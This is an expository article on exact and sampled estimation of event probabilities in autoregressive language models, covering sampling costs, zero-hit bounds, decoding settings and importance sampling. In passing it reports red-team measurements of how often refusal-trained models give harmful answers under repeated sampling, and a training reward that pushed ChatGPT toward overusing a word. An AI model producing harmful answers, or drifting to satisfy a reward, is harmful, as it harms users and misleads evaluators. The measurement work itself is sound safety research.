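# Exact and sampled estimates of event probabilities in autoregressive language models, and what each costs

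## What one model call returns, and how the cost of a probability is counted

Given some text, an autoregressive language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats until the output is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots run on models of this kind.

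Some people want to know how likely a language model is to produce a certain kind of output, such as instructions for building a bomb when someone asks for them, or a page of a novel reproduced word for word. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses for such probabilities, from detecting watermarked text to training a small model to imitate a large one. In principle, they can all be calculated from the model's next-step probabilities by multiplication and addition. But the computation grows with the number of outputs in the sum, and there can be more of these than any computer could handle. The usual alternative is to run the model many times and count how often the event occurs, which takes more runs the rarer the event is.

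### Tokens, the chain rule and events

A language model handles text as tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use, and V is the size of that set. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, V is 50,257. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far. For any prefix, the model returns V probabilities that add up to one, and this list is the conditional distribution of the next token. One entry is for a special end token, which stops the output.

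The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule of probability. For an output of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, with the end token counted as the last of them,

p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}).

The vertical bar means "given", and every term is also conditional on the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then a full stop a probability of 0.5, then the end token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the full sequence "Paris.", called its joint probability, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

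Joint probabilities get small quickly. An output of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) describes a major advantage of autoregressive models: this sum gives the exact log-probability of any observation. Several other families of generative model require an intractable calculation to get the same number.

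An event is a set of possible outputs, such as all responses that contain a given word, and its probability is the sum of those outputs' probabilities. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) put a range of questions into this form, such as whether one token will appear before another or how many times a token will appear in the next K steps. A rule about tokens determines which outputs belong to each of these events. There is no such rule for "the response is harmful", so a judge, which may be a classifier or another language model, has to sort the outputs. Exact computation adds up the model's own probabilities for every output in the set, so it has no sampling error.

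Some events take almost no computation to evaluate exactly, even when they contain infinitely many outputs. For example, the probability that the output begins with "Paris" is the 0.8 from the first step, because the probabilities of everything that can follow "Paris" sum to one. Re and colleagues call this the prefix probability. It is a marginal probability, the probability of part of a sequence, summed over all possibilities for the rest. The sum simplifies here because the open positions come after the specified part. When the open positions come first, the sum doesn't simplify this way. For example, the model may assign a different probability to "a" as the third token for every pair of tokens before it.

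### Scoring a text and generating one

Computation can be counted in conditional distributions or in model calls, and the two are easy to confuse. A conditional distribution is the list of V next-token probabilities for a single prefix. A model call is one forward pass of the network, which takes in text and returns probabilities.

Computing the probability of a known string of T tokens requires T conditional distributions, one for each factor in the chain rule, and a single model call returns all of them. This works in transformers, the network design behind most current language models, because causal masking, which Cho describes, prevents each position from using any later token. The distribution for the 40th token therefore depends only on the prompt and the 39 tokens before it. If those tokens already exist, the hardware can process all positions in parallel.

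Generating T new tokens, however, takes T calls in sequence, because the program can't choose the 40th token until it has the 39th. *Lossless Acceleration for Seq2seq Generation with Aggressive Decoding* (2022) identifies this as the main bottleneck in running such models, and contrasts it with training, where the target text is known and the probabilities at every step can be computed in parallel.

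An auditor can compute the probability of one particular 500-token paragraph with a single call, while generating one sample of that length takes 500. The single call gives the exact probability, even if it is far too small to measure by sampling. Counting calls slightly understates the work of scoring, because a call over 500 positions does much more arithmetic than a call over one. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) is a study of how much longer a call takes as the number of positions in it grows. Boyd and colleagues also point out that in attention-based models such as transformers, even a single distribution takes more computation as the prefix gets longer. The number of sequential calls is a decent guide to waiting time but only a rough guide to total work.

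It is hard for a model to return the probabilities of the next two tokens together, without going through the first to reach the second, because there are so many possible pairs. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) notes that the joint distribution of two tokens needs V² values in general, which is about 2.5 billion for GPT-2. Methods that predict several tokens at once have often treated the tokens as independent, then checked the result with the ordinary one-token-at-a-time model.

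### Counting on a small tree

The same growth shows up in miniature with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and outputs of exactly three tokens:

```
prompt
├── a
│   ├── aa → aaa, aab, aac
│   ├── ab → aba, abb, abc
│   └── ac → aca, acb, acc
├── b
│   ├── ba → baa, bab, bac
│   ├── bb → bba, bbb, bbc
│   └── bc → bca, bcb, bcc
└── c
    ├── ca → caa, cab, cac
    ├── cb → cba, cbb, cbc
    └── cc → cca, ccb, ccc
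```

The 27 outputs are at the right-hand ends of the tree. The tree branches at the prompt, the three one-token prefixes and the nine two-token prefixes, and the model has a separate conditional distribution for each branch point.

Nine outputs satisfy the event "the third token is a", one for each pair of opening tokens. Computing the event's probability requires 13 distinct conditional distributions: one at the prompt, three after one token and nine after two.

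The event "a appears first at step three" is smaller, and Boyd and colleagues use it as their own illustration. It rules out any a in the first two positions, which leaves four outputs: bba, bca, cba and cca. Nobody needs to look past a branch that starts with a, so the count drops to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Output | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
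|---|---|---|---|---|
| bba | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| bca | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| cba | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| cca | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

The four products add up to 0.113, which is the exact probability of the event.

The usual formula, from Boyd and colleagues, counts the model calls needed for an exact answer as K times the number of strings in the event, where K is the number of steps. Here that is 3 × 4 = 12, which matches the twelve factors in the table. But all four factors in the first column come from the same distribution, the one at the prompt, and those in the second column come from only two distributions, one after b and one after c. For "the third token is a", the formula gives 3 × 9 = 27, but there are only 13 distinct distributions. The formula is exact for a single string and an upper bound for larger events, because any two strings share at least the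 prompt, and usually more.

The totals differ again when counted in model calls, because one call on the prompt followed by "bb" returns the distributions at the prompt, after b and after bb. Four calls therefore cover the smaller event and nine cover the larger one.

With a realistic vocabulary, sharing reduces the number of distributions only by a factor approaching K, because nearly all the branching points of a large tree are in its last layer. For "the third token is a" under GPT-2's vocabulary, the formula gives about 7.6 billion distributions, while the true count is about 2.5 billion. Each extra step still multiplies the total by roughly V, as the counts for other kinds of question also show.

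Simpler models let a program merge branches. In a first-order Markov chain, for example, the next token depends only on the current one, so the branches "bb" and "cb" have the same future and can be merged. Boyd and colleagues put the computation for looking K steps ahead in such a chain at about K × V², which is manageable. In a neural language model, the next-token distribution depends on the entire prefix. The probability of "a" can be 0.9 after "cb" but only 0.5 after "bb", so a program has to keep the branches separate.

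### What sampling costs

Monte Carlo sampling leaves most of the tree unexplored. It draws n outputs from the model and uses the share that fall in the event as the estimate. Re and colleagues give the standard results that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the procedure equals the true probability p, and that it converges on p as n grows.

The typical size of the error follows from the fact that each draw is a hit or a miss. A single draw, scored 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the standard error is

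√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rare event, the relative error (the size of the error divided by p) is more useful than the absolute error. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.005 for any p. But if p is one in a million, 99% of such runs will contain no hits and return an estimate of zero, which has an absolute error of one in a million and a relative error of 100%. *Monte Carlo and winning the lottery* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, makes the point that the error guarantees of Monte Carlo methods are absolute rather than relative.

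Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p) / (np)), which for small p is close to 1/√(np). The product np is the expected number of hits, so the relative precision depends on hits and hardly at all on misses. About 100 hits give a relative error of 10%. Setting the relative error to a target r and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1 / (p r²).

Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10,000 samples, and estimating a probability of one in a million equally well takes about 100 million. With that many samples, the estimate will be within 10% of the true value about two times in three. Getting within 10% nineteen times in twenty takes about four times as many samples.

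These formulas don't depend on vocabulary size, and output length matters only because a sample of K tokens takes K calls. Different samples can run in parallel, so the wait can be shorter than the total number of calls suggests. For the third-token question with GPT-2's vocabulary, 10,000 samples of three tokens need 30,000 calls, while the exact answer needs billions of distributions. Even for an event with a probability of one in a million, where sampling needs 300 million calls, it still takes less computation than the exact answer.

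Sampling still takes a lot of computation when each sample is a response of several hundred tokens that a judge has to read. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), which covers the problem for engineered systems, calls plain Monte Carlo "excessively costly" for small probabilities. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing from another distribution, the proposal, in which the event is more common, and reweighting the results to correct for the difference. According to *Safe Start* (2026), variance-reduction methods of this general kind can, in favorable settings, make the required number of samples grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. Finding a proposal that good for a language model is itself a research problem.

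### What zero hits prove

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 responses to a prompt and finds no failures. The estimated failure probability is zero, and the standard-error formula then gives zero too, which can't be the right measure of uncertainty. It makes more sense to ask which true failure probabilities would make it surprising to see no failures in 10,000 draws.

If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean draws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound, because a model with a higher failure rate would produce n clean draws less than 5% of the time.

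The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 procedures to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients each series had.

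If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how much the model will be used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a million queries a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 300 failures a day, which the test does not rule out.

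The 300 is a daily average at the highest rate the test leaves open. The true rate may be lower, and even at the highest rate, some days may have more than 300. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against a related mistake, reading the 3 in 3/n as an upper limit on the number of events in future trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observe that a one-in-a-million failure at a million queries a day happens once a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a particular day is about 63%.

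An audit can miss failures that are almost certain to occur after release, because models often receive orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) tabulates how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures in a test. With 10,000 trials, this happens 37% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and 90% of the time if it is 1 in 100,000. At a million queries a day, a model with the higher rate would fail about 100 times a day.

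Detecting an event is still much cheaper than measuring it:

| True probability | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |

The middle column also gives the number of samples, all without a hit, that would lower the upper bound to the probability in the first column. For example, to show that failures will average no more than one a day at a million queries a day, an auditor needs about three million such samples.

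All of this assumes independent draws, which is reasonable for repeated samples from one fixed prompt but much less so for a benchmark with many paraphrases of the same request. Kaur calculates that if a test's prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size falls to about 29% of the nominal one. A test with no failures also places no bound on the failure rate in actual use without some further assumption about how the prompts the auditor chose relate to real ones.

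### Decoding settings

Most systems adjust the network's conditional distribution before sampling from it, and these adjustments change every probability discussed above.

The most common setting is temperature, written T (not a length here). The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the last one falls to about 0.00012, or 1 in 8,200. At a temperature of 2, it rises to about 0.07. The token's probability differs by a factor of about 600 between these two temperatures, and the number of samples needed to measure it changes by roughly the same factor. Because the rescaling happens separately at each step, converting a string's probability from one temperature to another requires the whole distribution at every position, not just the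 probabilities of the chosen tokens.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Any output that needs a token outside the top k therefore has probability exactly zero, even if the unadjusted model could produce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines its probabilities under this kind of sampling. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it uses the probability that Llama 2 7B produces the text under top-k sampling with k = 40.

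At the far end, greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. Each prompt then has only one possible output, so the probability of any event is either zero or one. Greedy decoding can therefore miss events that occur under sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Repeating the greedy runs 10,000 times would have produced the same responses, apart from any differences caused by small numerical variations in the hardware.

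Low temperature does not guarantee safety either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) recorded failures in about 5.5% of runs at a temperature of zero, and found only modest differences between temperatures. However, these results are averages over many prompts, and the probabilities for individual prompts can change a lot with temperature even when the average changes little.

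Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it changes with the scoring rule and the sampling protocol even when the model stays the same. This is as true of exact probabilities as of sampled ones. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at a temperature of 0.7 applies only to the model at that temperature, and if the company running the model changes the setting, the auditor has to compute or sample the rate again.

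## The chance that a given token appears K steps ahead

The probability that a given token appears K steps ahead is a sum over every possible sequence of tokens in between. Boyd and colleagues studied how to estimate such probabilities in 2022 for autoregressive models in general, including models that predict purchases or clicks instead of words. They estimated how soon GPT-2 would end a sentence beginning "In my opinion", and how likely a phone user was to open a social media app before contacting someone directly.

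### Five questions and their exact costs

The table lists five basic questions, in which a and b stand for any two tokens. The middle column gives formulas for how the exact computation grows, where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n positions out of K. The last column gives the number of distinct conditional distributions that GPT-2 would have to supply when K is 3.

| Question | Growth of the exact cost | GPT-2, K = 3 |
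|---|---|---|
| Which token comes next? | constant | 1 |
| Which token comes at step K? | V^(K−1) | about 2.5 billion |
| Does a first appear at step K? | (V−1)^(K−1) | about 2.5 billion |
| Does a appear before b, within K steps? | (V−2)^K | about 2.5 billion |
| Does a appear exactly n times in K steps? | C(K, n) × (V−1)^(K−n) | about 2.5 billion for n = 1, about 150,000 for n = 2 |

The 2.5 billion is 50,257 squared, the number of possible pairs of opening tokens. Step four needs about 127 trillion distributions, and step five about 6 × 10¹⁸. A computer that produced a million distributions a second would finish step three in 42 minutes, step four in four years and step five in about 200,000 years.

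Ruling out one or two of the 50,257 tokens barely reduces the count, which is why the middle rows are so similar. Fixing tokens reduces it much more. If *a* has to appear twice in three steps, only one position is open, and the count falls to about 150,000.

The formula for "a before b" overestimates the computation by a factor of about V, because the calculation only has to follow prefixes of up to K − 1 tokens. Both tokens may take a long time to appear, so the calculation has no natural end. Stopping after K steps gives a lower bound on the probability that a comes first. Doing the same for "b before a" and subtracting the result from one gives an upper bound, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than one. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) report in an appendix that 30 steps left less than about 10% of the probability unresolved on most datasets. The exception was the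 phone data, where people keep returning to the same app.

### Why a Markov chain is cheaper

In a first-order Markov chain, a program can merge all the branches that end in the same token. It keeps V running totals, one for each token, where P_k(i) is the probability that token i comes at step k. The totals for the next step are

P_{k+1}(j) = Σ_i P_k(i) × p(j | i).

Each of the V new totals is a sum of V products, so one step takes V² multiplications and K steps take about K × V². With GPT-2's vocabulary and K = 10, this is about 25 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. For a neural model, the full tree would require the network to compute about 2 × 10⁴² distributions.

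Merging saves less computation when each token in the chain depends on more of the tokens before it. In a chain where each token depends on the last m tokens, the calculation takes about K × V^(m+1) operations, according to the appendix, because the program needs a separate total for every combination of m tokens. Neural language models' predictions depend on the whole prefix, so this kind of merging, called dynamic programming, doesn't apply to these models, as Boyd (2024) notes in his doctoral thesis, *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*.

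### Why no general shortcut is likely

A cleverer method might avoid the sum for some models, but probably not for all. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows why by constructing a model whose last token depends on a very hard counting problem.

A language model can be built from a logical formula with yes-or-no variables, such as "(A or B) and C". The model writes one random bit for each variable, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If those bits make the formula true, it writes the end token next, and if they don't, it writes another token first. Computing each conditional distribution takes little computation, because it requires at most checking one set of bits against the formula.

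The marginal probability that the end token comes straight after the bits is the share of all possible bit strings that satisfy the formula. For "(A or B) and C", three of the eight strings do, so the probability is 3/8. With m variables, it is the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so anyone who could compute it exactly could also count the solutions.

Counting the solutions of a formula is the standard example of a #P-hard problem, which is one at least as hard as every problem in the class of counting problems called #P. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that a related sum, over all the ways of splitting one string into tokens, is also #P-hard.

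*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the probability that a sequence of T tokens ends in the word "love". Computing it requires a sum over roughly V^T sequences. If every token were independent of the others, the model could return this probability immediately, but such a model would write very poor text.

The hardness result is about the worst case. It makes it very unlikely that one efficient method works for every model whose conditional distributions are quick to compute, but a particular trained model could have structure that makes an efficient method possible. Pachet and Roy also point out that the probabilities of some events are easy to compute for every such model, for example when the event depends only on the first few tokens.

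The result also doesn't rule out approximation. Sampling from the formula model gives a small absolute error however many variables there are, but the relative error can be large. If a formula has 100 variables and a single solution, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of zero.

No efficient algorithm is likely to estimate this probability to within 50% of its true value for every model. A model can be built to encode any given logical formula, so that the token has a nonzero chance of appearing K steps ahead exactly when the formula has a solution. An estimate within 50% would have to be zero if the formula has no solution and above zero if it has one, so the algorithm would decide whether any formula has a solution. That problem is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm for it is known.

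### Sampling only from the event

Plain Monte Carlo sampling wastes every sample in which the event doesn't occur. Sampling from the model's distribution restricted to the event would be ideal, but it requires dividing by the event's probability, which is the quantity we are trying to estimate.

At each step, Boyd and colleagues instead set the probability of any token that would rule out the event to zero, rescale the rest to add up to one, and draw the next token from the result. The event therefore occurs in every finished sample. This is a form of importance sampling, with the restricted distribution as the proposal.

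The proposal makes the event certain, so each sample needs a corrective weight, equal to the output's probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal. This ratio simplifies to the product, over all steps, of the total probability the model assigns to the allowed tokens.

The small tree from the previous section shows how this works. The event was that a appears first at step three, and its exact probability was 0.113. At the first step, the model gives 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c, so the allowed tokens have a total of 0.5, and the proposal draws b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4. Continuing in this way gives:

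| Output | Chance of drawing it | Allowed probability at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| bba | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| bca | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
| cba | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| cca | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

The estimate is the average weight of the samples. Its expected value is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.113, so the method is unbiased.

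Sampling from the restricted proposal is more precise than plain sampling. Its weights have a variance of about 0.016, compared with 0.100 for a plain hit-or-miss draw, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 120 weighted samples instead of about 780 plain ones. When one list of allowed tokens per step defines the event, the restricted proposal never has a higher variance than plain sampling, because every weight is between zero and one. It also needs no extra model calls, since the call that gives the distribution for drawing a token also gives the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is used to compute the weight.

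### Adding up the likeliest outputs

Beam search is deterministic. It extends the most probable partial outputs one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of them, called beams, at each step. Boyd and colleagues run it on the restricted proposal, so that every finished beam belongs to the event, then add up the beams' probabilities under the original model. The sum includes only outputs in the event and leaves some of them out, so it is a lower bound on the event's probability.

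The bound can be far below the true value. With a single beam on the small tree, the search first picks b because it is more likely than c, then picks c, and ends with bca, which has a probability of 0.018. This is only 16% of the event's total probability of 0.113. The search misses cba, which has a probability of 0.072, because cba starts with a less likely token.

A variant of the method also limits the probability missed by the search to one minus the share of the proposal that the beams cover. In the example, bca has a probability of 0.45 under the proposal, so the shortfall is at most 0.55 (the actual shortfall is 0.095). A program could keep adding beams until they covered, for example, 90% of the proposal. The number of beams needed grew exponentially with K in the experiments, so Boyd and colleagues left this variant out of their main comparison.

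Their third method combines searching with sampling. It first uses beam search to find some likely outputs and adds up their exact probabilities. It then sets the probability of those outputs to zero in the proposal distribution, rescales the other branches to compensate, and estimates the event's remaining probability by importance sampling. The final estimate is the sum of the two results.

On the small tree, removing bca leaves a remainder of 0.095, and the variance per sample falls from about 0.016 to about 0.006. Removing an output is not guaranteed to reduce the variance. The appendix derives a condition for when removing another output does so, but checking it requires quantities that take a lot of computation. To decide how many beams to keep, the program splits the candidates at each step into a high-probability group and a low-probability group, and keeps the high-probability group.

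### How the methods compared

Boyd and colleagues tested the methods on four small datasets and on GPT-2. The datasets contained sequences of Amazon review categories, phone app use, student activity in online courses, and the text of Shakespeare's works, split into characters. Their vocabularies ranged from 29 to 98 tokens. For each dataset, the team trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. For GPT-2, they used the 350-million-parameter version with text from Wikipedia.

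Each test started from the first five tokens of a real sequence, took the token that actually came K steps later, and estimated the probability that this token would appear for the first time at that step. K ranged from 3 to 11 on the small datasets, with 1,000 sequences from each. The tests on GPT-2 used only 100 sequences and smaller values of K because of the computation involved.

To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the other methods as many model calls as the combined method had used. They measured relative error against exact answers for K up to 4 on the small datasets. For larger K, and for GPT-2, they used reference values from importance sampling with 10,000 to 100,000 samples. Sampling stopped when the variance fell below a fixed level, so these values are least reliable, relative to their size, for the rarest events.

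On the small datasets, the combined method had the lowest median error at every K. Beam search's error rose steeply with K on three of the four datasets. Ten times as much computation reduced the errors of importance sampling and the combined method by a factor of about three, as expected, since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

The team didn't run the combined method on GPT-2. The appendix gives these median relative errors for the other two:

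| K | Importance sampling | Beam search | Entropy of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 51% | 12.9 bits |
| 4 | 13% | 82% | 19.1 bits |
| 5 | 14% | 94% | 25.2 bits |

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution to be accurate. Drawing outputs uniformly from the event, without using the model to choose them, gave a median error of over 99% in all three cases.

The comparison with plain Monte Carlo sampling is less clear. According to the appendix, plain sampling consistently returned zero on the small datasets, even with the largest budgets, because the events were so unlikely. But many of the probabilities are also given there as around 0.1 or smaller, and an event with a probability of 0.1 should occur about 1,000 times in 10,000 samples. The ratio of the two methods' variances is a better guide. When GPT-2 was used to predict the end of a sentence up to 30 steps ahead,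 importance sampling had about a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same amount of computation. On the small datasets, its advantage in predicting the token at step K was largest for small K and mostly disappeared as K grew.

The error of importance sampling grows much more slowly with K than the size of the tree does. In a separate test with K up to 100, 10,000 samples kept the median error at about 25% or less on all four small datasets. Between K = 2 and K = 100, the median error rose from 1.6% to 2.1% for the Amazon reviews and fell from 12% to 5% for the online courses. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the starting tokens matter less as K increases, so the distribution moves towards the overall frequency of each token.

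### Why entropy matters

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. GPT-2's entropy at K = 4 is 19.1 bits, the same as if about 560,000 outputs were equally likely. A limit of around 1,000 model calls allows a few hundred beams, so it isn't surprising that beam search missed most of the probability. At K = 5, the equivalent number of outputs is about 39 million.

Boyd and colleagues plotted each query's error against the entropy of its proposal and found that beam search was much more sensitive to entropy than importance sampling. They then changed the entropy directly by raising the temperature of the phone-app model, and repeated the K = 4 queries. Beam search's error approached 100%, while importance sampling's approached zero.

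In the extreme case of a very high temperature, all tokens are equally likely, so every output in the event has the same weight and a single weighted sample gives the event's exact probability. Beam search, however, finds only one output per beam, perhaps a few hundred of the billions in the event.

When entropy is low, a few outputs can hold nearly all of the event's probability, as might happen with a passage the model has memorized. Beam search can find these outputs quickly and add up their probabilities exactly. Sampling can be inaccurate, because the proposal may rarely draw a continuation that holds much of the event's probability. On the small tree, cba accounts for 64% of the event's probability but only 20% of the draws. The phone-app model had the lowest entropy of the four, and importance sampling needed far more samples there. With 100 samples at K = 10, the median error was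 90% for the phone-app model and 19% for the Amazon reviews model.

### What later work has added

These experiments used small models, and GPT-2 had no training as a chatbot. Such training, often called alignment tuning, greatly reduces the entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that tuning reduced the effective number of choices per token in Llama models by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. The GPT-2 figures above are equivalent to about 80 choices at each open step. Three such steps have about 500,000 combinations, while three steps with 1.2 choices each have fewer than two.

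Beam search may therefore do much better on a modern chatbot than it did on GPT-2, at least for events that include the model's usual responses. The improvement is less certain for rare events. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which removes most rare continuations. The relevant entropy is also the proposal's, measured after the event has ruled out some tokens. A model can be very predictable in general and still have many unlikely ways of producing a particular word.

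Greater concentration also makes the exact sum more manageable over very short distances. In *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) computed the distribution of the token two steps ahead for Pythia and Llama-3 models. They summed over only the most probable next tokens, enough to cover 99% of the probability, and rescaled the result. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach 99%. The calculation was still so slow that the team used only ten text samples per task in their main comparison, and they call it feasible only for a few steps. The shortcut can also be off by up to about one percentage point, which matters little for a common token but could be the whole probability of a rare one.

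Another approach is to train the network to predict further ahead. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes models with extra output layers, called heads, each of which returns a distribution for a token further along, so one model call covers several steps. However, the heads are trained on text, so nothing guarantees that their distributions match the sum over the model's own next-token probabilities. In Mehra and colleagues' translation tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the correct second token was among the five most probable tokens 78% of the time using the sum and 67% of the time using the best of the trained heads.

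*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) offers two new estimators of the probability that a token will appear before some cutoff. The estimators are for models that predict a hospital patient's future as a sequence of medical events. The usual method is to generate 100 possible futures for each patient and count how many include the outcome, such as death in hospital. If the outcome affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a patient with ten times the average risk would still have a count of zero more than 90% of the time, so their estimate would usually be the same as an average patient's.

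One of the new estimators, REACH, forbids the outcome token while generating a future and records the probability p_i that the token would have had at each step. The estimate from that future is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the recorded probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.078. Mathematically, this is the restricted proposal from 2022 applied to the opposite event, that the token never appears. Solo and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and never has higher variance than plain sampling.

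The other estimator, SCOPE, adds up the outcome's next-token probabilities along ordinary samples, stopping if the outcome occurs. The same samples can be used for any number of outcomes. But the sum can exceed one, and its variance is sometimes higher than that of plain sampling.

In tests on 11 outcomes and two hospital datasets, the new methods ranked patients by risk as accurately as 100 plain samples did, while generating a median of 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer tokens. For the rarest outcomes, they generated more than 80 times fewer. Ranking patients is easier than getting each probability right. The methods reduced the number of tokens little or not at all for admission to intensive care in one of the datasets, probably because earlier events in the record usually signal it. Both methods need the outcome to be a single token, so any outcome that takes several tokens to express must first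 have its own label added to the data.

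## How often a given phrase appears in generated text

Developers sometimes need to know how often a model uses a particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a sharp rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. A playful "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI found that the training reward meant to encourage this personality favored such words. Goblin mentions in Nerdy responses rose about fortyfold between December and March, according to Northeastern Global News (2026).

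*SlopBench* (2026) compares how often models and people use stock expressions such as "delve" and "circle back". *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "a testament to the" in text from several companies' models but not in a comparable collection of human writing.

Counting works well for common words, but rare phrases need very large samples. Counting also uses only the token drawn at each step and discards the rest of the conditional distribution. A compromise is to sample the prefixes but compute the next token's probability exactly.

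### Replacing a hit with its probability

In the small tree from earlier, the event that a appears first at step three had a probability of 0.113, and a plain hit-or-miss draw had a variance of 0.100. Suppose the program stops after two tokens instead, and records the probability that the third would complete the event. It records 0.5 after bb, 0.2 after bc, 0.9 after cb, 0.1 after cc, and zero if an a has already appeared. Those four prefixes have probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08, so the average is

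0.03 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.113.

The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance falls to 0.064. The restricted proposal had a lower variance, 0.016, but it needs new samples for every event, while one set of ordinary samples works for any number of events.

Averaging an estimate over part of its randomness, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellization, never increases its variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for multiple-choice tests in which the model answers with its first token. Each question's score is then the probability of the correct answer, instead of a 1 or 0 for one sampled answer. In an example where these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this removes two-thirds of the variance. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) estimates the entropy of the next several tokens by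 averaging exact next-token entropies along sampled continuations. Two to four continuations were enough for a stable result.

### The potential estimator

A phrase can start at any position, so there are many steps to average over. Re and colleagues average over them using a potential φ, a function that assigns a number to every prefix. A good potential gives a running forecast of the final count, which the actual count replaces when the output ends.

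For any output, the final count equals the potential at the prompt plus all the changes in the potential along the way. The potential estimator replaces each change with its expected value over the next token:

φ(prompt) + Σ_t [ Σ_a p(a | prefix_t) × φ(prefix_t followed by a) − φ(prefix_t) ].

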